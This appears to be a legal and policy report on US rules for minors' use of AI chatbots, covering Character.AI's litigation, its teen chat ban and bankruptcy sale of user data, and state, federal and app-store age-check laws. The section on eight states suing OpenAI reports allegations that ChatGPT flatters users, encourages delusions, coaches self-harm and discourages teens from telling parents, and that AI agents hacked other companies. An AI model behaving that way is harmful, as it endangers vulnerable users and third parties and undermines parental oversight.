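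The order also bears on age checks. Conway ruled that the app was a product, and that Garcia could sue over defects in its design but not over the ideas it expressed. One alleged defect was that Character.AI did not confirm its users' ages. Florida makes a similar complaint about ChatGPT, though the state judge in that case does not have to follow Conway's ruling.

The case ended without a final ruling on either side's arguments, and no jury decided what had caused Sewell's death. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that Conway's court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that Character.AI also agreed to settle other families' lawsuits.

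### How the company shut minors out of chat

On October 29, 2025, while Garcia's case was pending, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Fortune (2025) reported that they could chat for up to two hours a day at first, with the limit shrinking as the date approached. The ban affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company cited questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

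The company relied mainly on age prediction. techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban* describes an in-house model that classified users based on the types of characters they chose and other data from the site and outside companies. Adults misclassified as minors could prove their age through Persona, an age verification provider. Character choice seems an unreliable sign of age, since many adults like cartoons, and the method requires the company to draw conclusions from conversations that may be very private.

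Child safety advocates praised the ban, but the age checks drew doubts as soon as the company announced them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). The Welsh government's education site, Hwb, warns that users enter their own birth date and can easily fake it. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, also calls the enforcement weak. The ease of lying at sign-up does not show how many minors the prediction model later caught.

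Minors kept their accounts. They could still read their old chats and make images, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* (Silberling, 2025) reported that the company also gave them "Stories", a format for creating interactive fiction with their favourite characters. The change, usually called a ban on minors, removed only open-ended chat, which was the main reason to use the app.

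### What young users did next

The ban distressed some teenagers. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025) quotes one who wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days." Such distress could reflect the dependence that worried the company, or the loss of a hobby. The Conversation's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) notes that many of the platform's character creators had been young, and describes their use as more creative than adults tend to assume.

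The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that as the most popular platforms became stricter, banned users looked for less restricted ones, including some of the dozens of new home-made chatbot sites. Campo, who developed one of these sites, told the reporters, "It’s scary how much people trust websites and send sensitive data," and admitted that the app still needed to encrypt that data. A teenager who moved to a site like that may have ended up with weaker safeguards and less privacy than before.

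This resembles the move from Pornhub to sites that ignored the age-check laws, but the evidence is much weaker. The Bureau's reporting shows that some users moved, but not how many of them were minors or how many others simply stopped.

### The bankruptcy and the minors' data

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and set out to sell its business under court supervision, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The opening bid for the app was $10 million, from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge required it to name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

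The sale of the app alarmed state governments because it included users' private chats. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company had 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The sale also included IP addresses and the risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) includes Florida among them.

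Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is paying $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on December 2, the company promised that the buyer would not receive under-18 accounts or their data. Adults' chat histories will move with the app. The court must still approve both deals and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

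The promise protects only minors the company knows about. A 15-year-old who gave a false birth date and got past the prediction model counts as an adult, so their chats would go to the buyer. So may the chats of someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18. The attorneys general had asked for protection of all chats that users wrote as minors, not just those in accounts that belong to minors now. The company did not say whether it would delete the data it is holding back.

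The sale also includes the AI models. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company may have built them from data it had no right to collect, and that the court should determine whether it did before anyone buys them. Removing a child's account does not erase whatever a model has already learned from the child's conversations.

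### The argument that replies are not speech

If a state imposed the restriction on minors that Character.AI chose for itself, it would have to defend that requirement under the First Amendment. The easiest defence would be that a chatbot's output isn't speech, because the state would then need only a reasonable justification for its age gate.

Garcia's lawyers told Conway that the First Amendment does not protect a chatbot's predictive text, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). A language model produces each reply by calculating which words are likely to come next. Nobody at the company chooses the sentences or knows what they will be, so it's hard to name a person whose message they express. A University of Colorado law clinic, TLPC, supported Garcia and urged Conway not to dismiss the case before the parties could gather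 evidence.

This argument would allow too much. Bambauer asks in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* whether Florida could then ban ChatGPT from criticising its governor. EFF, a digital rights group, raises the same danger and adds that judges can overlook the human choices behind a chatbot's words. Developers choose how to train the model, and Character.AI's users wrote many of its characters. The free speech group FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), criticised Conway for treating the output as non-expressive from the start.

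The users' own rights are a further problem for the state. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign governments that sent the mail had any. By the same logic, a person may have a right to read a chatbot's answer even if nobody counts as its speaker. Users are also plainly speaking when they type questions.

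Higher courts therefore seem unlikely to treat all chatbot output as unprotected. Judges already differed in May 2025. The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts Conway's order with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia state judge seemed more willing to treat ChatGPT's output as speech.

### The argument from product design

A state can avoid the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech by arguing that it is regulating a product's design. Conway's distinction between defects and ideas supports this argument. So does a newer ruling from August 2026, in which a federal judge refused to block California's law on addictive social media feeds and treated a personalised feed for minors as a "mirror" of the user's interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

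The distinction is harder to apply to chatbots. A platform can change the order of a feed without altering a single post, but a company that makes its chatbot less flattering changes what the chatbot says. Law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between an app's defects and its expression "illusory". He has a point about flattery and emotional questions. Notifications, time limits and memory are easier to separate from the content of a conversation. (Goldman also argued that a missing age check could never be a defect, because the First Amendment barred governments from requiring one. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age check a month later.)

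### The argument that an age gate is content-neutral

A state could also concede that the replies are speech and argue that its age gate applies whatever the chatbot says. The Eleventh Circuit accepted this argument for Florida's social media law, HB 3, because that law defines platforms by their features. If judges accept it for chatbots too, the age gate faces only intermediate scrutiny.

Courts elsewhere are divided. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in June 2026 in the dispute over its social media law, which a trial judge had struck down the year before. On the website Techdirt, where Masnick and Gellis write about these cases, the reaction was that age checks were spreading from pornography to the rest of the internet, as critics had predicted after *Paxton*. But trial judges in two other states went against social media laws in 2026:

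- In Virginia, a judge blocked a default limit of one hour a day for users under 16, according to Kalau (2026), in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*.
- In Nebraska, a judge blocked age verification and parental consent but let the state require a dashboard for parents, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

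These cases all concern services that carry other people's posts. A state would have to persuade a judge that the same reasoning applies to a service that generates the text itself.

### *Brown* and strict scrutiny

The companies' best precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to strike down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Court held that games communicate ideas just as books and films do. States may keep sexual material from minors under *Ginsberg*, but the Court refused to create a similar exception for violence. California argued that games were different because the player takes part in the violence. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that interactive stories were nothing new, citing children's books in which the reader chooses what happens next.

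The law then failed strict scrutiny. California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression, and the effects were small and similar to those of cartoons, which the state had not restricted. The games industry also already had a rating system that helped parents decide what their children could play.

Florida would face much the same objections if it barred minors from ChatGPT. The state's evidence on loneliness is also correlational, parental controls already exist, and an order against OpenAI would not apply to its competitors. California's law let parents buy the games for their children, but the order Florida wants makes no exception for parents who approve.

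Florida could answer that a video game has a script that a ratings board can review in advance, while a chatbot writes privately to one child and adapts to what the child tells it. The difference is real, and the evidence of dangerous replies about self-harm is stronger than any evidence California had. Two of the justices who voted against California's law, Samuel Alito and John Roberts, warned against assuming that new technology is just like the old. Justice Clarence Thomas, who later wrote the *Paxton* opinion, dissented in *Brown* because he thought there was no right to speak to minors without going through their parents. But *Brown* is still binding, and a lower court would need a good reason not to apply it.

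### A full ban or a ban on companion features

A state could bar minors from chatbots altogether, or it could bar them only from the features that make a chatbot a companion, such as a lasting persona, memory of earlier conversations and messages the user didn't prompt. The likely result depends on how a court classifies the law:

| How the court classifies the law | Ban on all chatbot use | Ban on companion features |
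|---|---|---|
| Chatbot output is not speech | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Content-neutral restriction on speech | Hard to defend, because it also blocks schoolwork and searches | Defensible with evidence that the features cause harm |
| Content-based restriction on speech | Almost certainly fails, because a feature ban is less restrictive | Uncertain, because parental controls might work as well |

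A ban limited to "romantic" or "emotional" conversation is easier to defend because it leaves alone most of what teenagers do with chatbots. But it is also more likely to face strict scrutiny, a harder legal test, because it depends on what the chatbot says. A ban on all chatbots looks content-neutral because it applies to every subject.

They can reduce that risk by defining features without mentioning subjects, as HB 3 does. A rule against keeping one persona and its memories across sessions would apply equally to a pretend girlfriend and a pretend history teacher. It would also deprive teenagers of some harmless uses, such as a tutor that remembers which topics they find difficult. This approach is less necessary for rules on sexually explicit chat because of *Paxton*.

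Character.AI's change helps the case for a feature ban. The company kept minors' accounts open and offered them Stories, which showed that a chatbot business can remove the riskiest feature without excluding minors altogether. A company fighting a full ban could cite this as a less restrictive option, but would find it harder to claim that a feature ban was impossible to carry out.

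## Chatbot laws in other states and bills in Congress

Florida has not passed a chatbot law, but at least 15 other states had passed one by December 2026. Most of these laws let minors use chatbots but restrict how the chatbots may interact with them, and few require companies to check ages. New York's newest law requires age checks starting January 1, 2027, and a bill in the U.S. Senate would require them nationwide.

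### How many states have chatbot laws

Published counts of states with chatbot laws range from 11 to 15. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists 11 as of June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Hawaii's governor then signed a similar bill, which brought that count to 12. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) had reported 12 before that, but it names the same 11 states. It also dates all of the laws to 2026, although California and New York passed their first ones in 2025.

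*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, which Gluck and Fryc (2026) maintain for the Future of Privacy Forum, has the highest count. In late August it listed 16 laws in 15 states, adding Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. Some of these laws are much narrower. Maine's, for example, only requires companies to disclose that a chatbot isn't human. So 12 is the better figure for states with a set of protections for minors, and 15 for states with any chatbot law.

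California and New York have each passed a stricter law since August, which brings the total to at least 18 laws in the same 15 states. The table lists the 15 laws in the 12 states with protections for minors.

| When it became law | State and bill |
|---|---|
| 2025 | New York S 3008C, California SB 243 |
| March 2026 | Washington HB 2225, Oregon SB 1546 |
| April 2026 | Idaho SB 1297, Nebraska LB 525 |
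| By June 2026 | Colorado HB 1263, Connecticut SB 5, Georgia SB 540, Iowa SF 2417, Rhode Island SB 2195 |
| By July 2026 | Hawaii SB 3001 |
| By August 2026 | New York S 9008C, part of the state budget |
| September 2026 | California SB 1119 |
| October 2026 | New York S 9051-B |

Governors have also vetoed chatbot bills. Katie Hobbs of Arizona, a Democrat, vetoed HB 2311 in June 2026. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed *AB 1064*, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom worried that the bill could amount to a complete ban on minors using them. He promised to work on a bill for the following year that would let young people use AI safely.

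Many of the laws are not yet in force, so it is too early to know whether they make chatbots safer for teenagers. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the starting date as January 1, 2027 in Washington and Oregon, and July 1, 2027 in Idaho and Nebraska.

### Protections for every user

New York's 2025 law, the first state law on companion chatbots, avoids age checks by applying its rules to all users. Operators must have a procedure for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, and must refer that user to crisis services. They must also regularly remind users that they are talking to software. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, which took effect on November 5, 2025.

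This law gives users of all ages the same protection without requiring a selfie or an ID, so nobody can lose that protection by entering a false birth date. The disadvantage is that the rules have to be mild enough for adults. A reminder every three hours bothers almost nobody, but a ban on romantic role play for all users would take away something many adults want and probably have a right to read.

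Most states have combined some rules for everyone with stricter ones for minors. Eichen and Leong found this structure in all 12 laws they compared, including Hawaii's. The general rules usually cover disclosure and self-harm. MultiState reports that Connecticut and Rhode Island also require a response when a user threatens to hurt someone else, and that the rules in Georgia and Washington also cover eating disorders. The rules for minors typically restrict sexual content, manipulation and some kinds of human-like behaviour.

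To apply the stricter rules, an operator has to know which users are minors. MultiState found that some states require age assurance first, while others apply the rules only when the operator knows, or should reasonably believe, that a user is a minor.

### California SB 243 and what an operator knows

California's SB 243 includes protections for minors but does not require an age check. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) summarises the law section by section. It covers companion chatbots and defines them much as Florida's SB 482 did, except that a chatbot need not ask unprompted emotional questions to meet the definition. Operators must have a protocol against content that promotes suicide or self-harm, whatever the user's age.

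An operator has three further duties to any user it "knows" is a minor:

- It must disclose that the user is interacting with AI.
- At least every three hours, it must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

The last duty appears not to cover written sexual role play in which the chatbot never tells the minor to do anything, although that was part of what Megan Garcia objected to in her lawsuit against Character.AI.

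The bigger weakness is that SB 243's duties toward minors apply only when an operator "knows" a user is a minor. The law doesn't require operators to check ages, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 22 gets the adult version. As under COPPA, an operator that never asks users their age has fewer duties than one that does. A "should know" standard reduces this advantage, because operators can't safely ignore obvious signs of age. But they would have to examine private conversations for those signs or risk a lawsuit for missing them.

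Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Oregon's law also provides $1,000 per violation, and Washington's allows private lawsuits. These sums add up for a service with millions of users, so they could encourage voluntary age checks, as SB 482's penalties might have done.

The restrictions on minors are becoming more detailed. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes Washington state's ban on "manipulative engagement techniques", which include imitating a romantic partner. A chatbot also may not tell a minor that continuing the relationship depends on a gift or purchase. The state requires reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

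### Which chatbots the laws cover

The states also disagree about whether these rules should apply to services like ChatGPT. According to Eichen and Leong, Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest laws. These laws cover any AI service open to the public that primarily simulates human conversation, even if it wasn't designed as a companion. Other states limit their laws to chatbots that can sustain a relationship, though Zweifel-Keegan warns that this can include an ordinary company's chatbot if it is friendly enough and remembers customers.

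McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were lobbying over these definitions, trying to word state bills so that some of their main products would be exempt. A narrow definition lets teenagers keep using homework tools without an age check. But it also leaves out general-purpose chatbots, even though a teenager can confide in one just as easily as in a chatbot sold as a friend.

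### New York's age check

New York closed most of that gap with a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which clearly includes ChatGPT. A chatbot for research or technical help is exempt only if it cannot answer questions on other subjects. Florida's SB 482 had a similar exemption but left its effect on ChatGPT unclear.

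The law lists 12 "unsafe" features. Some are plainly dangerous, such as encouraging suicide or advising a user to keep secrets from appropriate adults. Others are common in ordinary chatbots:

- claiming to be human or to feel emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
- giving personal opinions
- flattering the user
- asking about the user's emotions without a prompt
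- using health or other personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before.

An operator may offer these 12 features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. The law therefore requires adults to pass an age check only to use these features, not to use a chatbot at all. For example, an adult would need to pass one before the chatbot could remember an illness they had mentioned the previous week.

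The attorney general can write rules on acceptable age checks, and the law also uses rules made under the SAFE for Kids Act, New York's law on addictive social media feeds. If neither set of rules is in effect, an operator must use a reasonable method that guards against evasion. It can accept a user's own statement that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. The operator must delete the age information immediately after attempting the check, unless another law requires keeping it.

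These requirements only partly answer some of the privacy questions that Florida's Safe Screens Act leaves open. A face scan would still count as a method that doesn't require government ID, and deletion rules work only if companies and their contractors follow them.

### Mistakes and ordinary conversation

New York's law defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows is under 18. If a 16-year-old gets through an approved age check, the operator has not broken the rule on covered minors unless it knows the user's real age. Florida's requested order against OpenAI would leave the judge to decide whether such a mistake is a violation.

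The Business Council, a New York business group, opposed an earlier version partly because of this definition. Its *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argues that requiring an age check contradicts a test based on actual knowledge. The two rules can work together in the signed version, because the operator must carry out the check and the knowledge test protects the operator when an honest check gives the wrong answer.

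The group also predicted that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. The signed law doesn't do this directly, since a 15-year-old can use a chatbot with the 12 features switched off. But those features may be hard to switch off reliably. A chatbot that writes "great question" may be flattering the user, and one that acts as a maths tutor may imply a professional relationship. Each violation can cost up to $25,000, so a company might decide that excluding minors is safer than trying to prevent every such reply.

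Justine Gluck, who co-wrote the Future of Privacy Forum tracker, described the same problem to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, saying it was unclear where ordinary conversation ends and forbidden behaviour begins. Companies have only about nine weeks between the signing and January 1 to work that out.

### California's second law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. The law adds time limits for minors, mandatory safety plans and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Legislators named it after Adam Raine, whose death is also part of Florida's case against OpenAI.

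The version that legislators were considering in July would by default limit a child to one hour per conversation and two hours a day with the chatbot, and only a parent could change these settings. The chatbot would not use earlier conversations unless a parent agreed, and the operator would have to delete each conversation within 48 hours. Parents could also block access for a child under 16.

Age checks were part of the bill from early on. According to an earlier California Legislature analysis, operators could either establish users' ages under the state's Digital Age Assurance Act, which concerns age signals from phones and app stores, or give every user the protections designed for children. The second option would avoid collecting age data, but few companies would want to restrict adults as much as children, so a choice like this can lead to age checks without strictly requiring them.

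OpenAI supported SB 1119. Earlier in the year, it had worked with Common Sense Media on a ballot measure about chatbots, but they dropped it after critics argued that the legislature should handle the issue. Much of their framework then went into the bill. OpenAI's support is consistent with its response to Florida's lawsuit, in which it asked for binding rules for the whole industry. It also suggests that OpenAI can accept fairly strict rules as long as minors can keep using its product.

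The following table compares what a 15-year-old could do under one law of each type and under Florida's proposals.

| Rule | Must the operator establish age? | What a 15-year-old could still do |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law | No | Use chatbots on the same terms as an adult |
| California SB 243 | No | Use chatbots, with reminders and limits on sexual material if the operator knows they are a minor |
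| New York S 9051-B | Yes, before offering any of 12 features | Use chatbots with those features off |
| Florida SB 482 (failed) | Not expressly | Use companion chatbots with a parent's consent, and most others freely |
| Florida's Safe Screens Act (proposed) | Yes | Use chatbots without the restricted features |
| Florida's requested order against OpenAI | In practice, yes | Use other companies' chatbots, but not ChatGPT |

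The Safe Screens Act is closest to New York's new law, which a Democratic governor signed six days after Florida's Republican attorney general announced his proposal. Unlike the state laws described here, the order against OpenAI would bar minors from a general-purpose chatbot even when their parents approve.

Most chatbot laws still do not require age checks. In February 2026, AVPA found that no state required everyone to verify their age before using AI. Some states have since added age assurance requirements for particular protections. Even New York, which has one of the strictest laws, lets people skip the check if they accept a restricted version of the chatbot.

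### Challenges to the laws

News outlets do not appear to have reported any lawsuit against a state chatbot law by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the laws are constitutional, because several of the strictest have not taken effect. Companies also have less reason to challenge a law like SB 243, which requires reminders and a crisis protocol, than one that requires them to redesign their chatbots and check ages.

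New York's new law is likely to be challenged in court. Its rules on opinions, flattery and emotional questions depend on what the chatbot says, so a judge who treats the replies as speech could apply strict scrutiny. The state could more easily defend the rule against sexual material because of *Paxton*. The law also has a severability clause, so if a judge strikes down one of the 12 restrictions, the others can remain in force.

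Dickerson (2026) reported in November, in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, that the trade group NetChoice had sued New York over its social media law, the SAFE for Kids Act, and had also sued Vermont. The chatbot law uses the same rules as the New York social media law, but if those rules are not in effect, its own requirement for a "reasonable" method applies. A NetChoice victory in New York would therefore not automatically remove the chatbot law's age check, though the court's reasoning could help a company that challenges the chatbot law.

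### Eight more states sue OpenAI

States without a chatbot law can still act against a chatbot company. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Each filed in their own state's courts under consumer protection law, as Florida had done in June. The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) had reported a joint investigation by several states that same month.

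The states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to seem agreeable and compassionate so that users trust it and stay longer. They allege that it then encourages delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches some users to hurt themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT gets teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The lawsuits also include claims unrelated to age, about AI agents that allegedly hacked other companies.

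Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to how ChatGPT works, stronger user protections, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI. None of the requests it describes is a ban on minors, so Florida's September motion is unusual even among the states suing OpenAI.

Florida has some support for keeping minors off ChatGPT, at least for now. In August, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections on subjects such as suicide and sex. Common Sense Media said in October that some of these protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it could offer a safe product for teenagers. The release of ChatGPT for Teens complicates the states' lawsuits, because their examples may all predate it. OpenAI says it will keep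 improving its safeguards.

Chatbot laws have passed in both Republican and Democratic states, but the lawsuits against OpenAI come mostly from Republican attorneys general. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all eight attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have both passed a chatbot law and sued OpenAI. Counting Florida, 21 states have done at least one of the two.

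The lawsuits could still change how ChatGPT handles users' ages without a court ruling. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add child safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, in a settlement that covered nearly every state. OpenAI could agree to stronger age checks in a similar settlement. Like a Florida court order, that settlement would not bind other companies.

### The GUARD Act

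The GUARD Act (Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act) would do more to spread age checks than any other bill in Congress. A bipartisan group of senators introduced it in October 2025. It would ban companies from providing companion chatbots to anyone under 18, according to the ABA Journal, and it makes no exception for parental consent.

As introduced, the bill would also require every chatbot user, including users of general-purpose chatbots, to have an account and prove their age. Companies could ask for government ID or use another commercially reasonable method that reliably identifies adults. Typing a birth date would not be enough. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until the account holders passed an age check.

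A 15-year-old could then keep using a general-purpose chatbot for schoolwork if it did not count as a companion, but adults could no longer use any covered chatbot anonymously. New York's law limits adults' anonymity less because it requires an age check only for the listed features.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in the spring of 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). But when Gluck and Fryc updated their tracker in late August, the KIDS Act was the only federal measure on it that had passed a full chamber.

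### The House package and its Senate rivals

The House passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety bills, on June 29, 2026. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes the vote as overwhelming. The package's chatbot provisions come from the Safeguarding Adolescents from Exploitative Bots Act. When a House committee approved the package earlier in the year, Zweifel-Keegan described the main chatbot requirements as disclosure, a break after three hours of continuous use, and safeguards for mental health. These requirements resemble those in the milder state laws.

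Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless" and that a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own in August, on addictive design and chatbots. Gluck and Fryc list two Senate chatbot bills that had passed committee by then: the CHATBOT Act from Ted Cruz, a Republican, and the Youth AI Privacy Act from Ed Markey, the Democrat who helped write COPPA.

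The SAFE KIDS Act is at an earlier stage. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced it on June 23 with Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes a national framework covering safety, privacy and parents' control over their children's chatbot use. The sponsors are responding mainly to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship. The bill aims to make chatbots safer for children, whereas the GUARD Act starts from a ban.

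These bills have sponsors from both parties, and the House and the Senate disagree mostly about how far the rules should go. The dispute also involves the states, because a federal law could replace state laws that have already passed.

### Whether Congress could override the states

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states add stricter rules, or it can set a single standard and forbid states to go further. A single standard would solve the problem of differing state rules that Ambrose raises, but a weak one would also remove stronger state protections. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general opposed the preemption clause in the KIDS Act.

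The wording of such a clause could decide whether New York's age check stays in force. If the clause displaced only conflicting state laws, the check might remain, since a company could follow both a federal rule on breaks and a state rule on age. The check could be removed if the clause displaced every state law on the same subject.

President Donald Trump has pushed for a single national standard on AI. In a December 2025 executive order, he called for federal legislation that would override many state AI laws, but not state laws on "child safety protections". MultiState credits this exception with encouraging both Republican and Democratic states to pass chatbot laws while other state efforts on AI slowed.

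The child safety exception applies only to the legislation that the administration recommends to Congress. Another part of the order creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the exception does not expressly limit the task force's work. A state would also have to argue that its law is about child safety, which is easy for a rule on minors and companion chatbots but harder for a law that regulates what chatbots may tell users of any age.

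The order does not cancel any state law by itself. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* points out that only Congress or a federal court can do that. Congress has been reluctant, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Until Congress or a court acts, companies must follow each state's law, and any that want to offer New Yorkers the listed features must start checking ages on January 1.

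## App store and operating system age checks in Texas, Utah and California

New York's chatbot law requires each operator to find out which of its users are adults. Utah, Texas and California have given part of that job to the companies that run app stores and operating systems, mainly Apple and Google, and Florida's proposed Safe Screens Act would give them duties too. In Utah and Texas, the app store establishes a user's age and asks a parent to approve a minor's downloads. In California, the operating system gives apps an age range based on whatever birth date or age someone entered when setting up the device. Only the Texas law is in force so far, and it is still being challenged in court.

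### What app stores must do in Utah and Texas

Utah acted first, with SB 142 in 2025, and Texas followed later that year with SB 2420. Both laws, each titled the *App Store Accountability Act*, require app stores to place each person who opens an account in one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The store must link a minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent before the minor downloads an app or buys anything in one.

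Texas requires the store to verify that the linked adult has legal authority over the child and to ask for that adult's consent for every download and purchase. The store may not accept blanket permission, even from parents who want to let their 17-year-old choose her own apps.

Texas exempts some apps from the consent rule, including non-profit crisis hotline apps that don't require an account. Utah had a similar exemption, but legislators removed it in the *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (HB 498, 2026). A Utah teenager may therefore need a parent's approval to install a crisis hotline's app.

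In Texas, app developers must also give each app an age rating and notify the store before a significant change, and the parent must then consent again. Significant changes include new advertisements and anything that "materially changes the functionality or user experience", a category that could cover adding voice or memory to a chatbot. Utah's amendments dropped that category.

### A 15-year-old installs a chatbot in Texas

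If a 15-year-old in Texas opens a new Apple account to get a chatbot app, Apple requires her to join a Family Sharing group. An adult opening a new account can confirm their age with a credit card or a scan of a government ID, according to Thurrott's *Apple Now Makes Age Verification Mandatory for Using the App Store* (2026).

When a minor tries to download a chatbot app, her parent gets a request to approve it. The law requires the store to tell the parent the app's rating, the reasons for it, and what personal data the app would collect. If the parent agrees, the app installs. The family cannot turn these requests off.

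The app then receives her age range, 13 to 15, and confirmation that a parent has consented. Apple also tells the app how it established her age, iClarified reports. On an Android phone, Google's equivalent signal includes a status, such as "supervised" for a child's account, and the lower and upper ends of the age range. It also includes the date of the latest change a parent approved and an ID for that installation, which Google uses to tell the developer if the parent withdraws consent. Neither signal includes her name or birth date.

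The developer may use this information only for age restrictions, safety features and legal compliance, and must delete it after checking it. The app store has no deletion deadline and may keep what it needs for "compliance records". Once a parent has approved the app, SB 2420 does not require the chatbot to treat a minor any differently from an adult. The law regulates who can install the chatbot but leaves its responses to other laws.

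Texas requires checks only for new accounts, so none of this happens if she opened hers before the law took effect. Apple applies its rules to accounts created from June 4, 2026. Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)* gives May 28 as its start date and adds that Google has been sending signals in Brazil since March. The system may also have had early faults. In a July thread on Apple's developer forum, *DeclaredAgeRange API not triggering in regulated regions (Brazil, Utah)* (2026), one developer wrote that Apple's software did not recognise a Texas account as eligible for age features, though a forum post can't show how common the problem was.

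### The same app in California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, in October 2025 and an amending bill, AB 1856, in September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which applies from January 1, 2027. The law covers computers as well as phones, but not operating systems under open-source licences, which let anyone copy and change the software.

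If the 15-year-old lived in California, her parent would enter her birth date or age while setting up the phone, and the operating system would convert it into one of the same four ranges. She could then download the chatbot without her parent's permission, because legislators removed provisions on parental controls before passing AB 1043, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). When she first opened the app, its developer would have to request her age range.

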